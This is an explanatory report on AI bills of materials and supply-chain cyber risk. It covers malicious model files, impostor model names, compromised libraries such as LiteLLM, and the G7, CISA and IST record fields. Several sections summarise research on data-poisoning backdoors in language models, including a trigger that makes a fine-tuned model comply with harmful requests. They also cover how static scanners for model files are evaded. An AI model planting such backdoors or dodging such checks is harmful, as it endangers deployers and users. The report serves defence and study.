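# Transparency standards for AI models and cyber risk in AI supply chains

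## AI supply chains and the records that describe them

An AI supply chain consists of the training data, models, ordinary software, hardware and online services that go into an AI product, and the companies and volunteers who supply them. Few products come from a single maker. A firm that sells an AI assistant has often taken its model from another company, which trained it on data that other people collected, and the customer usually sees none of this. The proposed remedy is an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a structured, machine-readable record of the models, datasets, software and services in an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists an ordinary program's components and their dependencies (the other software each component needs to run).

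Much of the interest in these records comes from cybersecurity. A vulnerability is a weakness in a component that an attacker can exploit, and once somebody publishes one, every organisation downstream has to find out whether it runs that component. The standard example is Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021 in a small library that programs use to keep logs. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) puts the number of software projects that contained it as a hidden dependency at more than 10 million. An organisation with a software bill of materials (SBOM) can, at least in principle, look up whether it is affected. For AI the SBOM falls short, as Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft points out in a paper for the industry group SAFECode, because it may contain nothing about the training data, the pre-trained models or their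 configuration.

### From training data to the buyer

Take an invented but ordinary product: a tool that drafts a hospital's discharge letters from doctors' notes.

A research group might collect medical text from public websites, remove duplicates and spam, and publish the rest as a dataset. At that point the group knows the dataset's whole provenance, meaning where it came from, who made it and what they did to it, but later holders know less. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), separates three things "source" can mean: who handed over the data, who created the dataset, and where the underlying material came from. An AI company should at least be able to name whoever handed it the data, but it may have no way to find out the underlying sources or what cleaning and filtering took place before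 the data arrived. Even the country of origin is hard to state for a dataset with material from all over the world.

Next, an AI laboratory trains a base model on that dataset and many others. Training produces the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which the laboratory stores and distributes as files. A file of weights contains no list of the data used to train it, so others can learn what that data was only if the laboratory records it. Many of the largest commercial developers treat training data as a trade secret, along with lineage, the part of provenance that says which earlier models or datasets something derives from. Gaps will therefore be common among, in Friedman and Leiserson's words, "precisely the suppliers whose models are most widely used". Information can be missing because a supplier doesn't know it or won't disclose it, and a buyer would like to know which.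 A field explicitly marked as not known or not disclosed is a "known unknown", which is much more useful than a blank.

A start-up then fine-tunes the base model by continuing its training on a smaller, specialised dataset, here a few thousand discharge letters, until the weights suit the task. The result is a derivative model, a term that also covers models made by merging several others, by distillation (training a new model to imitate an old one's outputs), by compression, or by conversion to another file format. The start-up knows its own letters in detail but knows the base model only from the laboratory's description.

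A volunteer then compresses the start-up's model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and uploads the result to a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can download models and datasets. The volunteer may not know about the letters, and nothing requires them to link the new file to the old one. Friedman and Leiserson call lineage critical for tracing newly found risks, but concede that it becomes hard to state precisely after heavy retraining or merging.

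Once the model is on the hub, it is no longer obvious whose it is. The memo distinguishes a model's supplier, from whom the user obtained it, from its origin, the organisation that first created, trained or published it. The model's name is not enough to identify either, because people reuse and abbreviate names. A file can be identified by its hash, a short value that a program computes from the file and that changes if the file changes. The usual way to check a file's integrity, meaning that it is still the file its maker released, is to compare hashes. A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key or identity approved the file and that the file has not changed since. Neither a matching hash nor a signature is evidence that the model was good to begin with, because a maker can sign a sabotaged model without knowing it.

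The integrator is the company that assembles the product. It combines the model with a user interface, perhaps a database that the model can search, and many software libraries, each of which depends on further libraries. The integrator understands this assembly better than anyone else, but it has to work out many of the software details itself. According to Ngo, the documentation for models on hubs tends to lack the software package details needed for vulnerability management.

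If the integrator instead rents a closed model from a hosting service, it knows even less. Ngo expects a record for a closed model to contain perhaps only generic facts, such as the vendor's name, the model version and a file hash. If the file never leaves the vendor's servers, nobody outside can compute the hash, so the record may lack even that.

Finally the hospital, the deployer, runs the tool on real patients. It knows how staff use the letters and what happens when one is wrong, which nobody upstream knows. All it has about the components is a contract, a manual and a product name. These gaps could have arisen without anyone lying, because each party passed on only what the sale or the upload required.

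### Four kinds of document

Suppose a researcher now announces that somebody planted malicious text in the research group's medical dataset. The hospital wants to know whether its letter-writing tool is affected. Several kinds of transparency document might exist along the chain, each useful for answering different questions.

| Document | What it covers | What the hospital can learn | What stays open |
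|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | One model's purpose, training, evaluation and limits, mostly in prose | The start-up built the model for English discharge letters and saw errors in drug doses | The software the model needs and, often, the datasets behind it |
| Dataset datasheet | One dataset's contents, collection and intended uses | Where the medical text came from and how the group filtered it | Which models anybody later trained on it |
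| SBOM | Software components, their versions and their dependencies | Whether the product contains a vulnerable library | Usually, everything about weights and training data |
| AIBOM | Models, datasets, software and services, and the links between them | Whether the dataset sits anywhere behind the product, if every party recorded it | How the model behaves, and whether the planted text had any effect |

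The hospital can get a direct answer to its question only from the AIBOM, because it joins facts that are otherwise recorded separately. A datasheet cannot list models built after it was written. A model card can name the dataset, but there is little standardisation in what these cards include, and the hospital would first have to work out which card belongs to the compressed copy it is running.

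An analyst could perhaps do all this by hand for one product, but a hospital has many. In the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies consider the volume of software in modern organisations too high for manual assessment. This is why the machine-readable part of the definition matters.

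The other documents are still needed alongside an AIBOM. Friedman and Leiserson insist that any AIBOM must include or accompany a full SBOM, and they want it to refer to model cards for information that does not fit into fields. They say the AIBOM shows what a system consists of, but not its state or behaviour at a given moment. To learn about the errors in drug doses, the hospital still needs the model card or, better, its own tests.

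### How the idea developed

Manufacturers drew up bills of materials long before software existed. Zhang and colleagues trace the practice to First World War engineering drawings that listed weapon parts, and then to the system IBM used to track millions of parts for NASA's Apollo programme in the 1960s. For software, SPDX, a data format from 2011, helped developers keep track of packages and their licences. CycloneDX, which the security foundation OWASP released in 2018, focused more on vulnerabilities that a product inherits from its dependencies. These are still the two formats in wide use.

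AI researchers had a separate tradition of documenting datasets and models, mainly for human readers. Zhang and colleagues date the proposals for both dataset datasheets and model cards to 2018, and Hugging Face later adopted model cards for the models on its site.

A US executive order of May 2021 made the security of software supply chains a federal concern. On 12 July 2021, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the first "minimum elements" for an SBOM, the basic fields it should contain. These did not include hashes, and only top-level dependencies had to be listed. The document provided for known unknowns but did not separate what an SBOM's author did not know from what the author chose to withhold. CISA and its partners fixed these problems only in July 2026, when they replaced the NTIA document.

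The AI and software documentation traditions met in June 2023, when CycloneDX added fields for model cards and data. SPDX followed in 2024. In August 2023, two CISA staff members, Lai and Spring, wrote in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that AI models and the data they depend on belong in SBOMs because AI is software. Advocates of AIBOMs still cite this statement, but it is one sentence in a blog post about secure engineering in general. It does not specify which facts about a model or dataset to record, and deciding that has turned out to be the hard part.

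The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries have worked on a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI, led by Germany's BSI and its Italian counterpart. They began with a concept paper, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (BSI, 2025), published in June 2025. On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI", arranged in seven groups of fields. The group states that these elements are not mandatory and do not create a standard.

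The general SBOM guidance that CISA issued two months later applies to AI software but adds no fields for models or datasets. It mentions that model cards and data cards may be useful and refers readers to the G7 list. Agencies have revised the baseline for the software in an AI product after five years of use, but the first list for its models and data is only a few months old.

### The case for an AIBOM

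Friedman and Leiserson give strategic, economic and operational reasons for wanting these records. The records would have to meet very different requirements for each.

The strategic reason is to establish that supply-chain risk management covers data and models, as it already covers software. The hospital would ask where its model came from, just as it asks who makes its infusion pumps. This purpose requires the least from an AIBOM. A contract clause requiring the vendor to know what is in its own product might achieve much of it, and the memo proposes such clauses as a starting point.

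The economic reason for these records is that they let buyers see where a model's components came from. Without them, a hospital can't distinguish a start-up that documents its discharge letters carefully from one that uses whatever it can find, so the careful start-up gets no commercial benefit from its work. In theory, once buyers can see provenance, sellers have a motive to improve it and to avoid badly sourced components. This assumes that buyers compare the records and can tell an honest record from one that a careless seller has merely filled in.

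The operational reason for keeping AIBOMs is speed. When the researcher announces the planted text, the hospital's security team searches its AIBOMs and learns whether to switch the tool off. For ordinary software, CISA and its partners assert that organisations with SBOMs respond significantly faster than those without. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, makes a similar claim for AI, but neither source gives a measurement. Searching for a flawed component also demands the most from the record, because the most valuable finding is often that the component is absent. The recipient can then conclude that the flaw does not affect them, but only if the list is complete, up to date and about the files that are really running.

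Friedman and Leiserson advocate AIBOMs but accept that the records do not by themselves significantly improve a customer's supply-chain security. They say the records make it possible to understand new information about a risk and respond quickly. Friedman is not a neutral party, since he led much of the US government's SBOM work at NTIA and CISA. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also considers an SBOM for AI insufficient alone and wants organisations to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

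An AIBOM therefore lowers cyber risk only if it accurately describes the files in use and the buyer has the tools and staff to act on it. For example, a hospital that receives a faultless AIBOM but only files it with the contract is no safer.

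## How a compromised model, dataset or package reaches a buyer

An attacker can reach a buyer without breaking into the buyer's computers, because every party in the supply chain passes on what it receives. To reach the hospital that uses the letter-writing tool, someone could plant text in the medical dataset, interfere with the start-up's fine-tuning, upload a fake copy of the model to the hub, or hijack one of the integrator's software libraries. The evidence for these routes is very uneven. Criminals have used hijacked libraries to steal from real companies, while the best evidence on poisoned training data is an experiment in which researchers attacked their own models.

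### Model files that run code

To share a model, developers first serialise it, which means saving it from the computer's memory to a file that others can load. Much AI software written in Python does this with a format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, which the computer carries out as it loads the file. An attacker can add an instruction that starts another program or opens a network connection, and it will run with the same permissions as the program that loaded the model. Some other formats, such as SafeTensors, prevent this by storing only weights.

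In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) built a tool called ModelShield to find out how common such files are. It loads and runs each model in an isolated process, records the model's requests to the operating system (such as to open a file or contact a server), and compares them with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. They scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and another 40,000 from the hubs ModelScope and Kaggle. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the uploads scanned there. An earlier scan that they cite, MalHug, found 91 among more than 705,000 models, or about one in 7,700. The two scans used different methods, so the higher rate in the later one isn't good evidence that the problem is growing.

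The true number is probably higher than 41. As a check, Ali and Case ran four other scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspected by hand everything that any of them flagged. They found eight malicious models, of which ModelShield had caught five. That would put the rate nearer one in 1,250, although eight models are very few to extrapolate from.

Most of the 41 may not have been meant to cause harm. Ali and Case describe only two as real-world malware. Someone uploaded one of these on 27 March 2026 as a version of Qwen2, a well-known language model. The genuine weights would have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was only 10.2 kilobytes and contained a single instruction that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere type commands on the victim's machine. The hub counted 108 downloads over three days, and none of its scanners flagged the file. The other,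 presented as a small fine-tuning add-on, collected details of the machine and its user accounts and sent them to outside servers.

Neither case has a named victim, and the accounts or models had "test" in their names, so they could conceivably have been experiments. Still, anyone who loaded the models would have given a stranger access to their machine or its data, and would at most have noticed that the model seemed not to load properly. The tiny file size was visible, but users can load a model without checking it. Loading a file once without incident isn't a sufficient test either, because 19 of the 41 models did nothing malicious until someone used them.

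### Look-alike and re-registered names

Developers usually download a model by its account name and model name, and the hub sends whatever files are currently stored under that name. An attacker can register an account whose name differs from a trusted one by a single character, or copy a popular model's description onto their own page. Ngo lists the impersonation of model publishers among the threats that security organisations have documented. The fake Qwen2 model is an example. Its description gave people a reason to download it, and its pickle file carried out the attack.

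Re-registration is more dangerous because it works even if nobody at the buyer misreads anything. If the start-up behind the discharge-letter model closes its hub account and the hub lets a newcomer take the old name, any program that still requests the model by that name will receive the newcomer's files, even if the integrator carefully reviewed the program a year earlier. The name identifies only whoever controls the account now. Comparing the files with a hash recorded when the model was approved would reveal the switch.

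Ali and Case give no rate for either trick, because they scanned for harmful behaviour and would have passed a misleading copy with harmless contents. Somewhat more is known about ordinary software. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which programmers install Python libraries, receives 700 to 800 new projects a day. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most of the malware there arrives as new packages, either under names that resemble popular ones or with a plan to persuade people to install them. The report treats the hijacking of a package that people already use as a separate kind of attack.

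### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from public websites they do not control. An attacker who gets text into the training data can try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a phrase no ordinary user would type. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so the usual tests may not detect the backdoor.

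Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. At 0.1%, a figure used in earlier work, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) would take 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

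The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write sensible text until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of text generated with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

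The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents the model had seen, not their share of the total. The 13-billion-parameter model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, but this made no real difference.

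Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in a cheaper experiment, in which they resumed training an existing model, Pythia, and taught it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. When they then continued training on clean data only, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Further training therefore helps somewhat, but a developer could not rely on it to remove an unknown backdoor.

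The figure of 250 documents may not hold for real attacks on commercial models. The attack tested makes a model produce gibberish, which is a nuisance, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure during training. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code might take many more documents. The largest model tested was also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The researchers put the documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters, which might well remove half a page of random characters. Still, the experiment undermines the idea that a large model is safe because its training set is too big to poison.

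The researchers poisoned and tested the models themselves, so nobody was harmed, and the experiment does not show how often poisoning happens in practice. The lack of known victims is weak evidence that poisoning is rare, because victims are unlikely to notice a backdoor that works properly.

A buyer would have almost nothing to inspect, because the poisoned training documents don't come with the model. Many public model pages don't name the datasets either. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated records from the pages of almost 98,000 Hugging Face models and found that model-card information, which includes datasets and limitations, was sparse.

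### Tampering during fine-tuning, merging and conversion

Poisoned data can also enter after the base model is finished. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. They add that there is less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to poison the web.

They did test what would happen if an attacker managed it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on a mixture of harmless instructions, harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful requests containing a trigger paired with compliant answers. The resulting model refused harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. Similar-looking phrases did not set it off. As in the training of base models, whether the attack worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding more clean examples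 had little effect. They repeated part of this on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, so an attacker doesn't need the model's weights.

This result is more worrying than the gibberish. If the start-up had bought some of its discharge letters from a contractor with a grudge, the fine-tuned model could do well on every test the start-up ran and still do something dangerous when someone who knew the phrase used it. This evidence also comes from a demonstration on the researchers' own models, so it does not show how often real attacks happen.

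A developer who merges models combines their weights, for example by averaging them, and may have no access to the training data behind any of them. A backdoor in one model could survive the merge or fade, and the developer would have to test for it without knowing the trigger. The merged file differs from every source model even if no one has tampered with it, so a changed hash isn't proof of tampering.

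Converting a model to another format can compromise it, even though the weights are supposed to stay essentially the same. A program that converts a pickle file into a safer format may first have to load it, which can run any code hidden inside. That code could take over the converter and alter the weights before they are saved. The buyer would then receive altered weights in a format with a good safety reputation, and could not tell from the converted file alone what had happened on the machine that produced it. *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on loading pickle files more safely, cites a report titled *Hijacking SafeTensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, so researchers have at least considered this risk on a real hub.

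### Compromised software packages

The attacks shown to have hurt people used ordinary software. In 2026 attackers twice took over releases of LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models. It is an attractive target because it often has access to the keys and passwords for all those services. According to PyPI, it is usually installed about 15 to 20 million times a week.

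The March attack began on the 19th, when a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a tool that developers use to scan software for vulnerabilities. Its maker, Aqua, had already discovered an earlier intrusion and replaced its credentials, but over several days instead of all at once. Aqua explained in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) that an attacker who still had a working credential could have copied the new ones. LiteLLM depended on Trivy, and the attackers got a token that let them publish new versions of LiteLLM on PyPI.

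Attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March. Both contained code that collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. One of them ran this code whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. Endor Labs, a security company cited in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, found that the malicious code was absent from the project's public source repository, so a customer who reviewed that source would not have found it.

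The sources disagree about the scale. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads and says the versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), say about 40 minutes in *Security Townhall Updates*. The programmer Willison (2026) relays Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figures deserve more weight because it runs the site and breaks down the time from upload to first report to quarantine.

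None of these numbers is a count of victims. A commenter in *liteLLM compromised?*, a thread on the Python community's forum, points out that mirror sites download packages automatically, sometimes repeatedly. Some victims never chose LiteLLM but used a package that depended on it. Hnyk identified 2,337 such packages, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions to be installed.

Nobody reported the malware to PyPI for 1 hour and 19 minutes. The official advisory, which Openwall (2026) reproduces, appeared at 16:15 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the first upload. Until then, a company checking its list of packages against published advisories would have found no warning about these versions.

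Mercor, a start-up that hires specialists to help train models for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed a breach connected to the March attack and called itself "one of the thousands of companies" affected. Meta suspended its work with the firm, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. An attacker might poison fine-tuning data through a contractor like Mercor, but the reports describe stolen data, not altered data. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data from the attack to 2,488 corporate domains.

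LiteLLM then tightened its release process, but attackers got through again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces this to a configuration file that someone at the company mistakenly published in May, which contained the master key to an internal tool. Staff removed the file and noted that the key had to be revoked, but never revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a login token there that gave control over all of LiteLLM's code repositories. The attacker later took two engineers' tokens as well.

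The attacker used two engineers' credentials to change the release process so that it fetched source code from "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm". Final approval normally had to come from an account locked to a device in the company's office, but the company had relaxed that rule the same week to release bug fixes faster. The attacker started the release as one engineer and approved it as the other. Jensen and Wang believe that the attacker could have switched off the rule anyway with the owner's token.

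So on 21 October the company's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, according to LiteLLM (2026). The signature did not help customers, because the legitimate process had produced it. The official source code for that version was clean, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, just as it had been in March. One visible sign was that the build record for the container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, named the repository with the extra hyphen. To notice this, a customer would have had to read that record and know the correct spelling.

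The malicious package was on PyPI for less than two hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that it was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was using stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models those logins could access, but no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

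There is no good estimate of how often this happens across all AI packages, but LiteLLM was not the only case in 2026. In May, a separate attack put malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages into circulation, including the official Python library of the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because it does not use Mistral's library.

### What file scanning can find

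Most scanners for model files are static, meaning they read a file without loading it and check it against a list of suspicious functions. They are quick, but their detection rates vary a lot. Ali and Case used ModelShield to find 41 malicious models on Hugging Face. ModelScan caught 12 of them, PickleScan 23, Fickling 33 and ModelAudit 38. Hugging Face uses PickleScan in its own checks. The comparison favors ModelShield, because the sample includes only models that it had detected.

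An attacker can evade such a list by using an equivalent function that isn't on it, or by packing the file so that the scanner cannot open it. Ali and Case tried 29 published evasion techniques. None of the four static scanners caught them all, and all four failed on the same five compression methods. Longer lists risk more false alarms, because harmless models use many of the same functions. In the check on 10,000 models, the four scanners together flagged 565, of which 557 were false alarms.

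PickleBall takes the opposite approach and permits only the functions that a given type of model needs. On a test set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files, it blocked every malicious file but also 51 harmless ones. Ali and Case's tool, which monitors what a model does when it runs, raised no false alarms on the same set but missed 37 malicious files. Many of these only printed a message or wrote a harmless file, so it is debatable whether they count as misses. Nine others did not show their behaviour because the test machine lacked software they needed or ran Linux instead of Windows.

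All of these tools look for code or its effects, but a backdoor in a model's weights contains no code. It consists of slightly different numbers, so a SafeTensors file with a backdoor can correctly pass a scan for hidden code. If the model was poisoned during training, there is also no clean version of the weights to compare it with.

Running the model does not solve this. ModelShield feeds each model an artificial input, which will almost certainly not contain the trigger. Even if it did, the model would produce bad text, which is indistinguishable from good text at the operating-system level. Testing the model's answers is more likely to work in principle, but the tester has to find the trigger, and phrases that merely resembled it had no effect on the fine-tuned models in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

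The table lists where each route begins and what someone with access to the right files could notice if they knew what to look for.

| Route | Point of entry | Visible trace |
|---|---|---|
| Model file that runs code | An upload to a model hub | Instructions inside the file, an implausible file size, or unexpected network connections when the model runs |
| Look-alike or re-registered name | The name that a person or program uses to fetch the model | A small difference in spelling, or a hash that no longer matches the approved copy |
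| Poisoned training data | Web pages or datasets that the developer collects | The poisoned documents, for anyone who has the training set; nothing recognisable in the weights |
| Tampering during fine-tuning, merging or conversion | Fine-tuning examples, the weights of another model, or the machine that does the conversion | Suspicious examples in the fine-tuning data; a changed hash, which legitimate changes also produce |
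| Compromised software package | The credentials or release process of a library | A mismatch between the package and its public source code, an odd entry in the build record, or a known bad version number once an advisory is out |

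## What a common record should contain and how it is written down

Hashes and lineage help a buyer only if someone records them, so it matters which facts the parties agree to record. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries proposed fields for AI in May 2026, and Friedman and Leiserson did so in their IST memo in June. Both groups assume that the buyer also gets the usual information about ordinary software.

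### The baseline for ordinary software

The list of minimum elements that CISA and its partners published on 29 July 2026 has 17 fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself: its author, the author's signature, its version, the time of its last update, the name and version of the data format, the name and version of the tool, and the stage in the software's life when the author generated it. The stage matters because source code and the finished package can differ. An SBOM generated from LiteLLM's public source code during the 2026 attacks would have described different files from the ones customers installed.

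The remaining eight fields describe each component: its name, version, producer, licence, identifiers, hash, hash algorithm and dependencies. An identifier is a standard code, such as a Package-URL, that a program can look up in a vulnerability database.

CISA also lists six practices, which it considers as important as the data. An SBOM should cover every component, including the dependencies of dependencies. Its author should issue a new one for every version of the software and correct errors promptly. Where information is missing, the author should state whether it is unknown or withheld. A recipient may treat the SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential data.

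Models fit this scheme only partly. The guidance lets SBOM authors leave out files that aren't code, and many people would class a file of weights as data. An integrator could arguably follow the guidance and deliver an SBOM that lists no model.

The dependency field would not capture the base model of a fine-tuned model that has its own full set of weights. CISA counts one component as a dependency of another if the other needs it to operate, and such a fine-tuned model can run without its base model. CISA does advise authors to record copied source code as if it were an included component. An author could stretch that advice to cover models, but CISA does not tell them to in its guidance.

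CISA also wants exactly one producer for each component, which is awkward when one company trained a model and another fine-tuned it.

### The seven clusters of the G7 list

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group wrote its AI fields to supplement the general ones and sorted them into seven clusters. The group treats all the clusters as equally important except the metadata, which describes the record itself, but some are more useful to a security team than others. The last column of the table marks the fields that would help most against the attacks on model files, training data and packages.

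| Cluster | Fields | What it covers | Most useful for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself | Author, signature, time of last update, dependency relationships |
| System level properties | 9 | The AI system as a whole | Components, and the flow of data to and from outside services |
| Models | 13 | Each model in the system | Identifier, producer, hash and hash algorithm, lineage |
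| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset used during a model's life | Identifier, hash, provenance, parent datasets |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system runs on | Libraries and frameworks |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and policies | Link to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Measurements of security and operation | Results of tests for resistance to manipulation |

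These add up to 50 fields. OpenRegTech's *G7 SBOM for AI* (2026), a machine-readable transcription of the document, also lists 50. Friedman and Leiserson report 48 without a breakdown, so it is unclear which fields they left out or merged.

Not all 50 fields are new. The ten metadata fields are the nine from the general SBOM list plus dependency relationships. Seven of the 13 model fields (name, identifier, version, producer, hash, hash algorithm and licence) are the general component fields applied to a model. So 17 of the 50 directly match fields in the July list, even though the G7 document came out first. CISA worked on both, and a draft of the general list had been public since August 2025.

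The hash is the model field that best links the record to a particular file. An author who doesn't have the file should mark the hash as unknown. The group's examples of "model properties" include the number of parameters, which a reader could use to spot a crude fake such as the tiny file uploaded as Qwen2.

Lineage has no field of its own. The group mentions it under "model description", along with the model's capabilities and known limitations, but descriptions tend to be prose, which a program cannot search reliably. The dependency relationship in the metadata is a better place for lineage, because the group defines it to cover a component that is "largely derived from" another as well as one that includes another. This definition is broader than CISA's in the July list, and more useful for models. An author could still put the lineage in the description and reasonably claim to have followed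 the group's list.

The group also has no named field for the file format of the weights, even though the format determines whether loading a model can run hidden code. An author could add the format under "model properties", which is open to further details, but a buyer can't count on finding it there.

For datasets, a single provenance field covers the original sources, the dataset's creator, and the methods used to collect, clean and label the data and to generate any synthetic data. There is no field for a dataset's version or date, so a buyer might have only the hash to tell last year's copy from this year's. Unlike models, datasets have no separate field for the hash algorithm, which CISA calls "critical for making component hashes useful". Several common algorithms produce hashes of the same length, so a recipient can't always work out which one the author used.

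The system cluster is useful mainly for its data-flow field, which covers connections to outside services, including web searches, and the protocols that AI agents use to communicate with each other. Without this field, a buyer might not learn that part of the product runs on someone else's servers.

Ordinary libraries could appear in two places. The G7 group puts an AI system's software dependencies and frameworks in the system cluster, but puts the software needed to deliver and run the system under infrastructure. LiteLLM could plausibly go under either heading, so after an attack like those of 2026, a security team would have to search both.

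The security cluster covers the supplier's controls and certifications, a link to contact details for reporting vulnerabilities, and a link to a database of known vulnerabilities in the model or system. Only the database link bears directly on whether a component is dangerous. The performance indicators include uptime, response speed and the time it takes to resolve incidents. These could matter to a buyer, but they describe how well a service runs and would do little to help anyone find a compromised component.

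The group considered a field for autonomy, meaning how far a system can make decisions by itself, because autonomy affects how much damage a compromise could do. It left the field out for now, partly because countries may address autonomy in other ways, such as through safety rules.

### IST's shorter list

Friedman and Leiserson propose 21 fields in draft legislative text at the end of their memo, 12 for datasets and nine for models. They discuss two more in the body of the memo: supporting documentation for datasets and a model's role in the system. They chose fields that they consider useful and achievable and that experts often raise. A supplier should be able to obtain the information easily, and different suppliers should fill in a field in much the same way.

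Eight of the dataset fields are meant for use more or less now: name, version or date, location, integrity reference, sensitivity, licence, supplier and creator. The integrity reference would normally be a hash, but very large or scattered collections of files can be difficult to hash, so the memo allows an equivalent method. The reference can show whether a dataset is identical to one already identified as compromised, which is closer to what the hospital in the earlier example would want to know.

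Even these fields are not all ready, because no universal scheme exists for describing how sensitive data is. Friedman and Leiserson think an extensible list of tags would probably work.

They put four other dataset fields (data origin, data lineage, country of origin and processing history) in a separate group because these are hard to standardise, and an accurate answer often doesn't fit a fixed format. The origin and the country may be impossible to pin down, as with the medical dataset behind the hospital's tool. Lineage requires a way to identify every earlier dataset and its version, and processing history relies on terms for cleaning and filtering that are not yet well defined.

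All four still appear among the 21 fields. Friedman and Leiserson argue that a supplier who can't fill in a field should mark it as a known unknown, and that asking for the information may gradually make it normal to provide it. This weakens their claim that people can implement the list today. If suppliers of the most widely used models mark all four fields as unknown, buyers will know what is missing but learn nothing about the data.

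The nine model fields are name, version, identifiers, integrity reference, licence, supplier, origin, lineage and supporting documentation. Friedman and Leiserson omit the model's role because the terms for it are immature, though they think a finite list of roles could work. They leave the software to the SBOM that must accompany any AIBOM, so their list has no equivalent of the G7 infrastructure cluster.

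A shorter list is not necessarily a weaker one. The table compares how the three lists treat facts that would matter after an attack.

| Fact | General SBOM list | G7 list | IST list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact model file | Hash and algorithm, if the author counts the model as software | Hash and algorithm | Integrity reference |
| Who made the model | One producer | One or more producers | Origin |
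| Who handed it over | No field | No field | Supplier |
| Its parent model | No field | Part of the description, or a dependency relationship | Lineage |
| The exact copy of a dataset | No field | Hash | Version or date, and integrity reference |
| Where the data came from | No field | Provenance | Supplier, creator, origin, lineage, country and processing history |
| File format of the weights | No field | No named field | No field |

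The row on who handed the model over matters when a model comes from a look-alike or re-registered account. An integrator that downloads a model from an impostor's page may in good faith record the famous laboratory as the producer. A separate supplier field would name the account that provided the file, and somebody could notice that the account doesn't belong to the laboratory. For ordinary software, CISA replaced the "supplier name" field with "component producer" because people had found "supplier name" ambiguous, particularly for distributors. Including both fields in the model record avoids having to choose between them.

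### A guideline or a floor

In their memo, Friedman and Leiserson object to the G7 agencies' use of the term "minimum elements". NTIA's 2021 list set a baseline of what the agency considered necessary for an SBOM to achieve its goals. The G7 agencies say their fields are not mandatory, which Friedman and Leiserson think makes it hard to argue that the list can serve as a baseline. They also criticise some fields as open-ended, especially "security controls" and "model input-output properties", and warn that shared definitions may have to be developed before organisations can fill them in consistently.

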